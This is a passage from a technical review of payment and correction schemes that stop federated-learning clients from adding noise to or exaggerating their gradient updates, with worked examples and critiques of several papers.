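Dorner and colleagues describe the noise level with the highest measured reward as an approximate best response. But a best response is one client's choice when the other clients' choices stay fixed, and in the simulation about 1,200 writers change their noise level together, so each writer's measured reward includes the effect of the damage done by all of them.

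A lone writer would gain far less. If the effects of the writers' noise simply add up, one writer at α = 9 raises the test loss by 0.042/1,199, or 0.000035. The next table applies the payment formula to groups of different sizes under the same assumption.

| Who adds noise at α = 9 | Gain per noisy writer | Net payment at C = 0.00005 | C at which noise stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.000035 | 0.096 | 0.00000002 |
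| One third of writers (group A) | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.00003 |
| Two thirds (group B) | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.00013 |
| Everyone | 0.126 | 0 | none |

The penalty that deters a single writer is about 1,800 times smaller than the one that deters all of group A. The curves therefore overstate both a single client's incentive to add noise and the penalty a server would need to deter it. This helps the scheme, because honest clients' payments shrink in proportion to C.

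A practical reason to move a whole group at once is that one writer's effect may take too many runs to detect. Suppose the final test loss varied by about 0.003 from run to run for reasons unrelated to noise (an invented figure). Bringing the standard error down to the size of one writer's effect would then take nearly 15,000 runs with the noise and as many without. A test with a few dozen clients instead of thousands would need less computation, because each client would have a measurable influence. It would also more closely resemble a consortium of firms.

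The curves show the best joint decision for a coalition of a third of the clients. This is useful because Dorner and colleagues have no proof that their scheme withstands collusion. On FEMNIST, such a coalition is worse off if it adds noise at α = 9, even under the lightest penalty.

But a real coalition could do better than group A, whose members each draw their own noise. Its members could agree in advance on a secret list of random vectors, one for each round, and all add the same vector. When two of them meet in a round of three, the honest client is furthest from the average and pays them. Averaged over the possible combinations of clients in a round, coordination cuts the coalition's payments at a given noise level to a third. It also raises the variance of the noise in the server's average by two thirds, because identical noise doesn't partly cancel the way independent noise does.

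If the damage depends on that variance, the coalition can do the same harm while paying a fifth as much. At C = 0.00005 it would pay about 0.013 to gain 0.042. To deter it, the server would need a C of about 0.00016, which is within the range Dorner and colleagues tried but five times what independent noise requires.

### Median aggregation

Dorner and colleagues also tried the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean on FEMNIST, with noise levels up to about 15. Without a penalty, the median reduces the damage at any given noise level. But group A can do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so it still gains from adding noise.

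In the earlier example, the median of three updates hardly moved however large the third one was, because only one client was bad. Here the server draws three writers at random from a population in which a third are noisy, so the chance that at least two of the three are noisy is 7/27, or 26%. In those rounds noisy clients are the majority, and more noise can push the median further and further away.

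The experiment is therefore a hard test for the median, and its result reflects the small size of the rounds more than the median itself. If the server drew 99 writers per round instead of three, fewer than one round in a thousand would have a noisy majority. Noise might still do some harm, because even a noisy minority can shift the median to the edge of the range of honest updates, but clients could no longer offset the median's effect just by adding more noise.

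The penalty still works under median aggregation, where the server measures each update's distance from the median. Dorner and colleagues used values of C between 0.000002 and 0.00001. The highest value is a fifth of the lightest penalty in the main runs, but large enough values in this range still make rewards fall as noise rises.

A likely reason is that the two defences strengthen each other. The median forces clients to add more noise to do the same damage, and the charge grows with the square of the noise, so a client that has to double its noise pays four times as much. A server that uses the median can then set a lighter penalty, which also burdens honest clients less.

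### What honest clients pay

Honest clients also pay, because their gradients differ from the average even without noise, but the amounts on FEMNIST are small. When all clients are honest and C = 0.0002, 90% of writers pay less than 0.006 over all of training, about a seventh of what group A gains from noise at α = 9. Payments are proportional to C, so at C = 0.00005, which is already enough to make this noise unprofitable, 90% pay less than 0.0015.

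On Twitter, the corresponding figure is 0.034 at C = 0.002, nearly half the damage from noise at α = 5. In their appendix, Dorner and colleagues describe typical payments on Twitter as comparable in size to the effects of heavy noise. This is probably partly because each user has few tweets, which makes even honest gradients noisy.

These figures are averages over ten runs for each client, which makes payments look more predictable than they would be. A writer might receive money in a run where they meet two people with similar handwriting, but pay in a run where the other two write very differently. Averaging removes much of this luck, but a real group of clients would probably train the model only once. The 90% figure also puts no limit on what the remaining tenth of clients, who are the most likely to object, would pay.

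In the simulation, unlike in the theory, writers use the same images in every round, which makes some of them pay repeatedly. Dorner and colleagues' proof about training over many rounds assumes that each client draws fresh data every round, so a client whose gradient is unusual in one round may well have an ordinary one in the next. In the simulation, someone with unusual handwriting is likely to be far from the average in all nine or so of their rounds. That person could predict the payments after a few rounds and would have a reason to leave.

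Dorner and colleagues don't train models on individual writers' data for comparison, so the simulation doesn't show whether leaving would be sensible. A model trained on one writer's data would probably be poor, because each writer has so few images and there are 62 kinds of character to distinguish. A writer should therefore be willing to accept a charge of 0.006 rather than leave, but a firm with a large dataset of its own could be better off leaving.

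### Aimed and well-timed manipulation

Clients in the simulation can add only random noise, with the same strength in every round. Dorner and colleagues leave out bias because its effect depends on its direction and on the model's current parameters, which makes it much harder to analyse. Their theory also excludes clients that adapt their noise to the course of training.

Random noise is an inefficient way to damage a large network. The largest block of the FEMNIST model has 6.4 million weights. Noise at α = 9 has an expected squared length of 81 in this block, but its expected squared component along any one direction a saboteur might choose is only about 0.00001. Most of the noise goes in directions that hardly affect the loss, but the client pays for all of it because the charge depends only on the length of the deviation.

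A client that chose the direction of its deviation could do more damage for the same penalty. For example, it might send its true gradient with the sign reversed, which pushes the model towards a higher loss on the client's own data. The penalty would still discourage this, but the measured value of C at which random noise stops benefiting a client is weak evidence of whether the penalty would be large enough to prevent it.

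Clients could also pay less by adding noise only late in training, since later rounds correct much of the damage from early noise. For strongly convex losses and a fixed learning rate, Dorner and colleagues prove that the effect of noise on the final model shrinks by a constant factor with each further round. Suppose that only noise in the last tenth of training affects the final loss. Group A could then stay honest until that point, still gain 0.042, and pay about 0.006 instead of 0.064 at C = 0.00005.

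The true saving is unknown, because early noise can have lasting effects on a neural network. But the example suggests that charging more in later rounds would be better. Dorner and colleagues' theory allows a different penalty weight for each round, although their simulation keeps the weight constant.

### How close to zero the best noise level is

Even for constant random noise, the experiment doesn't determine the best response exactly. It tests only a coarse grid of noise levels, and at low levels the differences in reward are small compared with the variation between runs. Whether the best level is zero or merely low depends on how the damage grows, and the rise of 0.042 at α = 9 is consistent with several patterns of growth.

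If the loss rises linearly with α, a little noise brings a gain proportional to α but a charge proportional only to α², so some noise is always worth adding. With the payment formula for group A, the best level is about 3 at C = 0.00005, for a net gain of 0.007, and about 0.7 at C = 0.0002, for a net gain of 0.002. If the loss instead grows with α², as the charge does, the best level is exactly zero once C is above 0.00003.

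The second case seems more likely for small amounts of noise. A small random push is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the effects proportional to α cancel on average, and those proportional to α² remain. The simulation is consistent with this but can't confirm it. The distinction is not very important for a server, because the remaining noise would be low and do little damage in either case.

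### Failed runs and corrected code

Training sometimes breaks down at high noise levels. In the theory, the server moves the model's parameters back into a fixed region whenever an update takes them outside it, but the simulation omits this correction. On FEMNIST, Dorner and colleagues regularly found that at noise levels above 6, at least one of the ten runs produced gradients that were no longer valid numbers.

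The reported loss increase at α = 9 lies in this range. A failed run has no meaningful test loss, so if the average covers only the runs that finished, 0.042 understates the damage. A failed run would be the best result for a client that cares only about harming the model. But a real server would notice the failure at once, and could restore an earlier version of the model and reject very large updates from then on. The measurements at α = 6 and below are a safer guide to what clients could get away with.

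The paper has also needed corrections. Dorner and colleagues thank Dimitar Chakarov, who later led the work on clients with different data, for pointing out a mistake in the code of an earlier version. They don't say what the mistake was or how much it changed the results. They found the separate mistake in their theorem on punishment without money, a missing limit on β, when they used a language model to help formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They have since added the limit. Formalising the theorems doesn't check the simulation code, so an independent rerun of the experiments would still be useful.

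## Clients who exaggerate their updates because their data differ

When clients' data differ, the shared model is a compromise between them. Even a client that cares only about its own accuracy can then gain by exaggerating its gradient, which moves the shared model towards one that fits its own data better.

Chakarov and colleagues illustrate the effect of exaggerated updates with four clients and a model with one parameter, x. Client 1's true gradient is 2x. If it sends 6x instead, training proceeds as if its loss were 3x² rather than x², and x settles at 0.94 instead of 1.25.

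| Client | Loss | Best x for this client | Loss if all are honest (x = 1.25) | Loss if client 1 triples its gradient (x = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (x − 1)² + 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3(x − 2)² + 2 | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | (x − 0.5)² + 3 | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Clients 2 and 4 also benefit, because they prefer a smaller x. Only client 3's loss rises, but it rises enough to raise the average loss.

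If the others stay honest, client 1 gains more by exaggerating more. If it scales its updates by a factor of a, the model settles at 7.5/(5 + a), which approaches client 1's ideal of 0 as a grows. Only the learning rate limits how far client 1 can exaggerate. At a learning rate of 0.1, training stops converging once a reaches 35.

But client 3 can retaliate by tripling its gradient too. The model then settles at 1.39 and client 1's loss is 1.94, which is higher than if both had been honest.

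Each client in the example could reach its own best x alone, so the example doesn't explain why they train together. Real clients join because they have too little data to find their best model alone, and this changes how much they want to exaggerate.

### When every client chooses its own scaling factor

Chakarov and colleagues add sampling error in a second game. Each of N clients wants to know the mean of its own data. It multiplies its sample mean by a factor a before sending it, and has to use the server's average as its estimate. The clients' true means vary around a common value with variance V, each sample mean has a sampling variance of S, and the common value itself varies around zero with variance P. In equilibrium, every client uses

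a = N(V + P)/(V + S + NP).

The table shows what this means for ten clients with S = 9 and P = 1 (invented values).

| Variance V between clients | Equilibrium factor a | Error of each client in equilibrium | Error if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 9.78 | 4.50 |

When the clients' data differ a lot, they all exaggerate, and each has more than twice the error it would have had if everyone had been honest. When their data are similar, they understate their sample means. This improves everyone's estimate, because pulling noisy estimates towards zero removes more sampling error than it adds in bias. So a client that only wants accuracy may either exaggerate or understate, depending on how unusual its data are and how many samples it has.

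### A charge on the length of an update

For training over many rounds, Chakarov and colleagues let each client multiply its gradient by a scaling factor a, whose absolute value must be at least 1, and add random noise. In each round, client i pays

C(‖mᵢ‖² − average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients),

where mᵢ is the update it sends. A client with a longer update than the others pays, a client with a shorter one receives money, and the payments sum to zero.

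A charge based on the length of a client's gradient suits clients with different data better than a charge based on distance from the average. Their honest gradients point in different directions, so a charge on distance would cost them all money, whereas a gradient's length doesn't depend on its direction.

Honest clients can still pay a lot. In the four-client example, the honest gradients at x = 1.25 are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. They sum to zero, so the model stays where it is, but none of them is zero, so the payments continue. In every round of training, client 3 pays 17.3C, and clients 1, 2 and 4 receive 1.3C, 9.3C and 6.7C. Client 3 pays only because its loss is the steepest. The bound that Chakarov and colleagues prove on an honest client's total payment therefore grows with the differences in gradient length between clients.

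A client can also reverse the sign of its gradient without changing its payment, because the payment ignores direction and the update's length stays the same. The action space allows this, since a = −1 has an absolute value of 1, but the proof works only if a itself is at least 1. An extension also lets clients change the direction of their gradients, provided that the component along the true gradient doesn't shrink.

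### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.1 covers FedSGD with smooth, strongly convex losses. The client's reward can be anything that depends on the final model, as long as it changes by at most L when the parameters move by a distance of 1. If the other clients are honest and the server uses a prescribed penalty weight for each round, then:

- the client's best response has a noise level of at most ε and scales the gradient by so little that the root-mean-square change is at most ε;
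- no strategy gains the client more than √2·LGε/N compared with honesty.

G measures how strongly changes in all the rounds together can affect the final model.

A distortion of size d can raise the reward by at most some multiple of d, but it raises the charge by at least C·d². For large distortions, the added charge exceeds the added reward, so the client keeps d below a limit proportional to 1/C. This limit falls gradually as C rises, unlike in the single-round game, where the noise switched suddenly from unlimited to none.

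The constants are a problem, though. For each round that follows a distortion, the proof multiplies its possible squared effect on the model by

2(1 − 2γm + γ²H²),

where γ is the learning rate and m and H are the smallest and largest curvature of the clients' losses. In the four-client example m = 2 and H = 6, so this factor is at least 1.78 whatever the learning rate. If 100 rounds follow, the penalty weight that the theorem prescribes is about three trillion times as high as in the last round.

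Real training on such losses instead gradually forgets old disturbances. The growth comes from the factor of 2 in front, which enters through a loose inequality for squared distances. Applying the triangle inequality to the distances themselves would remove this factor, and G would then stay finite at a suitable constant learning rate. Chakarov and colleagues don't do this, and in their experiments they use a constant C instead of the prescribed weights.

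### Earning money by sending less

A rule that charges clients for long updates also pays them for short ones, and it pays the most to a client whose update is close to zero. The theorem's proof excludes this case by assuming that a is at least 1.

The four-client example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose client 1 may choose any a ≥ 0 and keeps it for the whole of training, the others are honest, and client 1's reward is minus its loss. If training is long, nearly all payments fall in rounds when the model has already settled, so what matters is the penalty weight times the number of rounds, CT. A calculation that is not in the paper gives client 1's best response as

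a = (6/(CT) + 16)/99.2.

| CT | Client 1's best a | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.19 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| 0.072 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 1.37 |

Honesty is client 1's best response at only one penalty weight, about 0.072. At lower weights it exaggerates its gradient, and at higher weights it understates its gradient, accepting a worse model in return for money. Honesty is the best permitted action at every higher weight only if the scaling factor a must be at least 1, which rules out understatement. The prescribed weights are proportional to 1/ε, so a server that wants a stricter guarantee (a smaller ε) offers a larger reward for understating.

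The payments give clients a reason to give up influence by understating their updates, and in the game with sampling error clients sometimes understate even without payments. A client's desire for influence is therefore not enough to justify the assumption.

A partial fix would be to charge clients only for update length beyond the median and share the proceeds equally among the other clients. A client whose update is already shorter than the median would then earn nothing by shortening it further. But client 3, whose honest gradient is long, could still save money by reporting a shorter one.

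The proof compares payments only in the round in which the client distorts its update, but the distortion also moves the model and so changes later payments. In the example, when client 1 exaggerates, the model moves towards client 1's optimum and away from client 3's. This shortens client 1's gradient and lengthens client 3's, and both changes save client 1 money. For a small exaggeration, they reduce the cost per round from 12.5C to 7.2C for each unit of a.

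### Three large clients on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare

Chakarov and colleagues tested the charge on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. For each of three LEAF datasets, they pooled the original clients (3,597 writers for FEMNIST, 2,153 users for Twitter and 800 speaking roles for Shakespeare) into three large clients of equal size. One client multiplied its gradient by a constant factor, and the other two were honest. The deviating client's utility was the negative of its loss on its own test data, less its payments. Training ran for 10,650 rounds on FEMNIST and 3,550 each on Twitter and Shakespeare, with a learning rate of 0.06, and each curve is the average of ten runs.

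This design is closer to the definition of a best response than the earlier FEMNIST noise curves, because only one client changes its behaviour. That client provides a third of the data, so it noticeably influences the model.

Without a charge, exaggeration clearly raises the client's utility on FEMNIST and Shakespeare, but only marginally on Twitter. When C is large enough, utility falls as the scaling factor rises on all three datasets.

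Chakarov and colleagues repeated the test with FedAvg, where a client exaggerates the combined result of several local steps, and found the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence that both the incentive to exaggerate and the charge against it carry over from FedSGD to the protocol people use in practice. Exaggeration has a smaller effect with median aggregation than under FedSGD or FedAvg, and the charge still works.

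Exaggeration may help a client by pulling the model towards its own data or by speeding up training, and the curves don't show which. If the three gradients are similar and one client triples its own, their average grows by two thirds, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.06 to 0.1. In a run with a fixed number of rounds, that alone might lower the test loss for everybody. The three clients' data may well be similar, because each pool contains hundreds of writers, users or roles. Chakarov and colleagues plot only the deviating client's utility. They could distinguish the two explanations by plotting the other clients' losses too, or by first tuning the learning rate with everyone honest. If the other clients' losses also fell, the benefit would come from faster training.

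In the appendix, the deviating client adds noise instead of scaling its gradient, again on all three datasets. Chakarov and colleagues present these curves without discussing them. They are a weak test of the charge because the client would have little reason to add noise even without it. This client wants a good model for itself, and noise should normally make that model worse.

### Payments between neighbours

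Some groups of clients train without a server. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, design payments for this case. Each client has its own copy of the model and communicates only with its neighbours in a network. A round works as follows:

1. Each client takes a weighted average of its own parameters and its neighbours'.
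2. It moves the result one step against its gradient, which it may have exaggerated or blurred with noise.
3. It sends its new parameters to its neighbours.
4. For itself and for each neighbour, it computes the second difference, which is the new parameters minus twice the current ones plus the previous ones, and takes the squared length.
5. In each pair of neighbours, the client with the larger result pays the other C times the difference.

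Both clients in a pair know all the parameters involved, so each can check the amount paid. Every payment goes from one client to another, so the clients' net payments sum to zero.

Clients have the same incentive to exaggerate as they do with a server. Chen and Wang prove that if five clients estimate a mean in this way and one triples its gradients throughout, that client's squared error eventually falls to (5/7)², or 51%, of what it would have been without the exaggeration. The group's average error rises.

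The second difference measures how much a client's step has changed since the previous round. If an honest client's parameter goes from 10 to 9 to 8, the second difference is 8 − 18 + 10 = 0. If the client triples its second step, the parameter goes from 10 to 9 to 6, the second difference is −2, and its square is 4. Chen and Wang prefer the second difference to the length of a single step because honest steps largely cancel while a distortion remains.

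But if the client triples *every* step, the parameter goes from 10 to 7 to 4 and the second difference is zero again. The proof doesn't cover this pattern, because it compares an honest and a distorted step that follow the same two earlier positions. With random batches of data, steady exaggeration is still detectable because it also triples the random variation between steps. The charge then depends on how noisy the client's gradients are, so a client could reduce it by using larger batches.

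### Whether the gain can grow without limit

Chen and Wang object that under earlier payment rules, including the one by Chakarov and colleagues, a client's possible gain from distortion grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. Those rules cap the distortion in each round, but the cap doesn't shrink to zero, so the client can keep adding to its gain.

The theorem's upper bound grows with the number of rounds, but this doesn't show that any client could gain that much. In the four-client example, client 1 can't gain more than 1.56 from a better model, however many rounds are run, because that is its whole honest loss. For strongly convex losses, a tighter proof would probably keep the bound finite as the number of rounds grows. The objection is still a fair criticism of the guarantee as stated, which becomes useless after a finite number of rounds.

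One solution is to shrink the permitted distortion over time. In round t, the step size is proportional to 1/(t + 1)ᵛ and the permitted distortion to 1/(t + 1)ʳ. A client's possible gain in a round is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so its total possible gain over infinitely many rounds is finite if v + r is greater than 1. Because the distortion fades, the model also converges to the exact optimum.

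For FEMNIST, Chen and Wang use v = 0.55 and r = 0.51. The total over infinitely many rounds is then about 17 times the first round's term, and the total after 10,000 rounds is 7.7 times that term. If the permitted distortion stayed constant, the total after 10,000 rounds would be almost 140 times the first round's term. The improvement therefore matters for training of ordinary length too. However, Chen and Wang acknowledge that a stricter guarantee requires a higher C and therefore larger payments, which might make some clients unwilling to take part.

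### Five clients in a ring

Chen and Wang tested their payments on FEMNIST and Shakespeare with five clients connected in a ring. They divided the data unevenly so that the clients' distributions would differ. Two clients distorted their gradients and the other three were honest.

Without payments, the two clients' average utility rises as they exaggerate more. Payments shrink this gain, and when C is large enough, the clients do best by being honest. In a further test, the two clients choose the combination of scaling and noise that maximises their measured utility. Without payments, this raises the training loss and lowers the test accuracy, and payments reduce both effects.

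The penalty weight in the FEMNIST version of this last test is 100(t + 1)^0.08, which only doubles over 10,000 rounds. This formula is simpler than the one in the proof, so the runs show that payments between neighbours can work but don't test the guarantee for endless training. Two clients also change their behaviour at once, so the curves don't show a single client's best response.

Without payments, adding noise also raises the two clients' utility. This is puzzling because Chen and Wang define a client's reward by its own loss, and noise should normally increase that loss. A little noise sometimes helps a neural network generalise, but they don't say whether this explains the result.

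They also assume that the scaling factor is at least 1, and they defend this more explicitly than Chakarov and colleagues do. A client that sends a zero gradient still moves when it averages its parameters with its neighbours', so its second difference isn't necessarily smaller than theirs. The client also ends up with a worse model.

This makes understating less attractive but doesn't rule it out. A client can still benefit if understating brings it more money on average and C is high enough for that money to make up for a worse model. Chen and Wang acknowledge that saboteurs, who don't mind a bad model, might collect payments by always using very small gradients. The honest clients whom the payment scheme is meant to protect would then be paying the saboteurs.

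### Undoing the distortion instead of charging for it

A server can also estimate the update a client would have sent if it were honest, and use that instead. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2024) propose one such method, RFL-Self, in *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning*. It involves no payments and keeps the contributions of clients with unusual data, whose contributions the median would largely discard.

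The clients they have in mind do more than scale their updates. Suppose there are N clients, s is the selfish client's true update and o is the average of the others' updates. The client sends

φN(s − o) + o.

When the server averages all N updates, it gets φs + (1 − φ)o, where s is the selfish client's local update, o is the average of the other clients' updates, and φ is the selfish client's share of the result. An honest client has φ = 1/N, and at φ = 1 the selfish client replaces everyone else's contribution with its own. The client doesn't know o, but it can estimate it from the previous round by subtracting the update it sent from the total.

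Augello and colleagues simulated FedAvg with 50 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). Each client had images from only two of the ten classes. A single selfish client could reduce accuracy by up to 36%. On CIFAR-10, its own accuracy rose with φ. Two selfish clients gained only up to φ = 0.3. Beyond that, they did badly along with everyone else, because each kept trying to cancel the other's ever larger updates. With three or more selfish clients, training failed to converge.

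RFL-Self works in four steps:

1. The server computes the length of every update and finds the median length.
2. It flags every update that is longer than the median.
3. It mixes each flagged update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates, in the proportion that gives the result the median length.
4. It averages these corrected updates with the ones it didn't flag.

The second step treats about half of all clients as suspects, even if everyone is honest. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore flags only updates whose length exceeds the median by more than 2.5 times a robust estimate of the spread.

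In one example, five clients each send an update of two numbers. The selfish client's true update is (0.40, 0.90), but with φ = 0.5 it sends (1.39, 1.46), whose length is 2.02. The median length is 1.10 and the limit is 1.75, so the server flags the update and corrects it to (0.52, 0.96). The average of all five updates is then (−0.11, 0.61), close to the (−0.13, 0.60) it would have been if the client had sent its true update. Without the correction, the average would have been (0.07, 0.71).

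The next table shows RFL-Self's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at φ = 0.3. Downscaling shortens a flagged update to the median length without changing its direction.

| Selfish clients out of 50 | Normal clients: RFL-Self | Downscaling | Median | Selfish clients: RFL-Self | Downscaling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 52.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
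| 5 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 56.2 |

All three methods prevent the collapse. RFL-Self works best for normal clients, but it usually beats downscaling by only one or two points, and the standard deviations for normal clients are six to ten points. On MNIST, RFL-Self and downscaling are usually less than one point apart.

The table doesn't show whether a client still benefits from being selfish. That would require comparing a selfish client's accuracy with what the same client would get by being honest under RFL-Self. Comparing it with other clients isn't enough, because their data differ and may be easier or harder to classify.

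### What the server has to assume about the distortion

Augello and colleagues name three conditions under which the server recovers the true update exactly:

- The average of the other clients' updates hardly changes from one round to the next.
- The median of all updates is close to the average of the honest ones.
- The selfish client's true update is about as long as the median length.

The method also relies on the selfish client's formula. The update the client sends lies on a straight line that starts at the others' average and passes through its true update, so the server can recover the true update by moving back along this line until the length is right.

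If a client multiplies its update, the result isn't on that line. Suppose the client in the five-client example sends (1.20, 2.70), three times its true update. The correction then gives (0.15, 1.09), which is more than twice as far from the truth as before. Plain downscaling gives (0.45, 1.00), which is much closer. The best way to undo a distortion therefore depends on which distortion the client has chosen, and a client that knows the server's method can choose a different one.

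The selfish client can also stay below the limit. In the same example, it could multiply its true update by almost 1.8 without the server flagging it. The rule in RFL-Self allows less exaggeration but alters more honest updates. Augello and colleagues leave clients that adapt their selfishness or collude to future work.

FairRFL also gives more weight to clients whose data the model handles badly. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on WISDM-W, a dataset for recognising people's activities, a selfish client could raise accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadruple the variance in accuracy between clients. Augello and colleagues report that FairRFL corrects this. But clients compute the weights from their own losses, which gives them another number to misreport. Although the tests include a selfish client that inflates its reported loss, the design assumes that clients can't tamper with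 the local training step.

Augello and colleagues note that clients have much less reason to interfere with the shared model if they receive models adapted to their own data, but they rule out this option because they want a single model for everyone. Where clients can continue training on their own computers, they could start from a shared model trained on honest updates and adapt it to their data without making the shared model worse for others.

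## Noise added to protect privacy

A client may also add noise because its update could reveal its data. Someone who sees a gradient can sometimes recover the training examples by searching for ones that would have produced it. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its gradient before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust the server. Adding more noise reduces leakage but makes the shared model less accurate.

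The privacy budget ε, which is unrelated to the ε in ε-incentive compatibility, limits the leakage. For any two inputs a client might hold, a given output can be at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. At ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.1, so the output reveals very little. At ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 15 it is 3.3 million. With Gaussian noise, which gives a slightly weaker form of this guarantee, ε is inversely proportional to the noise level.

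A competitor in the mean-estimation game gains from its rivals' errors and can subtract its own noise, so the loss of accuracy gives it no reason to limit the noise it adds. A client that only wants privacy, and uses the shared model as it is, stops at a moderate level because more noise makes the model worse and each increase adds less protection. If it could subtract its own noise afterwards, as in a single round of averaging, the noise would not make its own copy of the model worse, and it would add as much as possible.

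### A charge on noise the server can't see

Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, give each client a type s between 0 and 1, which only the client knows. A client with a high s cares more about privacy than about accuracy. It chooses its noise level α to minimise

(1 − s) × training error + s × K/α,

where K/α is its privacy loss and K is a constant. The client gets all the benefit of its own noise, but the others bear most of the damage, so it adds more than is good for the group. Hong and Duan prove that there is no limit to how many times higher the clients' total cost can be than the lowest possible total.

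Like Dorner and colleagues, they charge each client a penalty of C times the squared distance between its update and the average, where C is the weight they write as β. The server then refunds every client the same amount, set so that payments balance on average.

The server doesn't need to observe the noise for this to work. In any one round, it can't tell how much of a client's distance from the average is noise, but the client knows that adding more noise raises its expected distance and therefore its expected charge. If the server knows how clients weigh privacy against accuracy and money, it can calculate the C that leads them to add the amount of noise it wants.

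Suppose four clients have similar data, all have s = 0.5, and all report it, so the server gives their updates equal weight. Let the training error be 16Δ + 2Δ², where Δ is the standard deviation of the noise in the average, and let the privacy loss be 10/α. (These numbers are invented.) A client's own noise adds 9α²/16 to its expected squared distance from the average. By Hong and Duan's equilibrium condition, every client then chooses the α that solves

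1 + α/8 + 9Cα/8 = 5/α².

The left side is what the client loses by adding a little more noise, which is 1 + α/8 in accuracy and 9Cα/8 in charges. The right side is what it gains in privacy.

| Penalty weight C | Noise level α | Privacy loss | Cost per client after the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 2.87 | 1.05 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
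| 10 | 0.73 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 21.1 | 12.5 |

The clients do best with a penalty of C = 2.87. A heavier penalty makes the model more accurate, but the clients lose more from reduced privacy than they gain from the added accuracy. At C = 40 they are worse off than with no penalty.

The noise falls gradually as C rises, rather than switching suddenly as it does in the mean-estimation game. The privacy gain from extra noise is very large when α is small and shrinks as α grows, so there is always a point where it equals the loss from adding more. No finite penalty reduces the noise to zero.

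### When clients report their own types

In practice, clients differ in how sensitive they are to privacy loss, and they have to report this to the server. Hong and Duan allow two types, low and high sensitivity. The server uses each client's report to predict its noise, weights its update by 1/α² based on that prediction, and uses a different C for each type. Given how common each type is, the server also pays each client a larger reward when the number of low reports is more probable. With four clients and equally common types, the probability of two low reports is 6/16, and the probability of no low reports is 1/16. If all four clients report high sensitivity, each therefore gets only a sixth of the reward it would get if two reported low.

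Hong and Duan work out the equilibrium noise for three patterns of reporting:

- If everyone reports the same type, all updates get equal weight and face the same C, as in the example above.
- If everyone reports the wrong type, the server bases both the weights and the penalties on wrong predictions of the noise.
- If everyone is truthful, the weights match the actual noise.

The penalties and rewards are then chosen so that truthful reporting is the pattern that leaves clients best off. But this comparison assumes that all clients switch patterns together, so it doesn't show that truthfulness is a single client's best response. A single false report hardly changes the reward's probability factor. With 100 clients and equally common types, going from 50 low reports to 51 lowers the factor by only 2%.

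The reward formula also fails when the two types are equally common, because it divides by zero. If everyone swaps types in that case, the count of low reports has the same distribution as before, so the server can't detect the swap from the count.

A bigger problem is the noise level that the penalties are meant to produce. With weights of 1/α², Hong and Duan's condition for the lowest total cost makes α inversely proportional to s. A client with s = 0.75 cares more about privacy than one with s = 0.25, but should add only a third as much noise. With these weights, the condition doesn't give the lowest total cost. If four clients use α = 2, the noise in the average is 1 and their privacy losses add up to 4K/2 = 2K. A single client with α = 1 gives the same noise at a privacy loss of K if the other three hide their data completely. This solution is better in the model because the training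 error depends on the noise but not on how much data the clients contribute. The condition does give the lowest total cost when the weights are equal, as in the worked example.

Hong and Duan simulated 100 clients with types 0.25 and 0.75, who trained a simple classifier on MNIST for 30 rounds. The charge lowered the clients' total cost and helped most when the two types were about equally common. The result supports the general idea of charging for distance, but not the claim that the scheme finds the best noise level for each type.

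With many clients, it is also hard to calculate how each one responds to all the others. Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, simplify this by letting each client respond only to the population's average privacy setting. They prove that an equilibrium exists if clients with different privacy preferences choose from a finite list of settings.

### Tokens for less noise

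Clients may care more about getting a good model than about money. Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, therefore reward clients with tokens, which they need to buy newer versions of the model. In the simplest version, where tokens expire after one round, a client proceeds as follows:

1. It learns the token price of a new model and how many tokens each privacy budget earns. A budget of εₐ earns exactly enough for one model.
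2. It decides whether to take part and commits to one budget for the whole of training.
3. In each round, it trains on its own data, adds noise, sends its update and receives its tokens.
4. It buys the new model and decides whether to continue.

If the client chooses a privacy budget below εₐ, it won't have enough tokens to buy the new model. It can't save up tokens, and the rules forbid it to continue training from an old model, so it has to leave. With a budget above εₐ, it gives up more privacy without getting a better model. Its best response is therefore to use exactly εₐ or not to take part.

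It stays as long as

V(t + 1) − V(t) ≥ c(εₐ),

where V(t) is the value of the model after round t and c is the privacy cost per round. Suppose the model's value rises by 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in successive rounds (invented numbers) and the privacy cost is 4. The client then takes part in four rounds and quits before the fifth, where it would pay 4 for an improvement worth 3.

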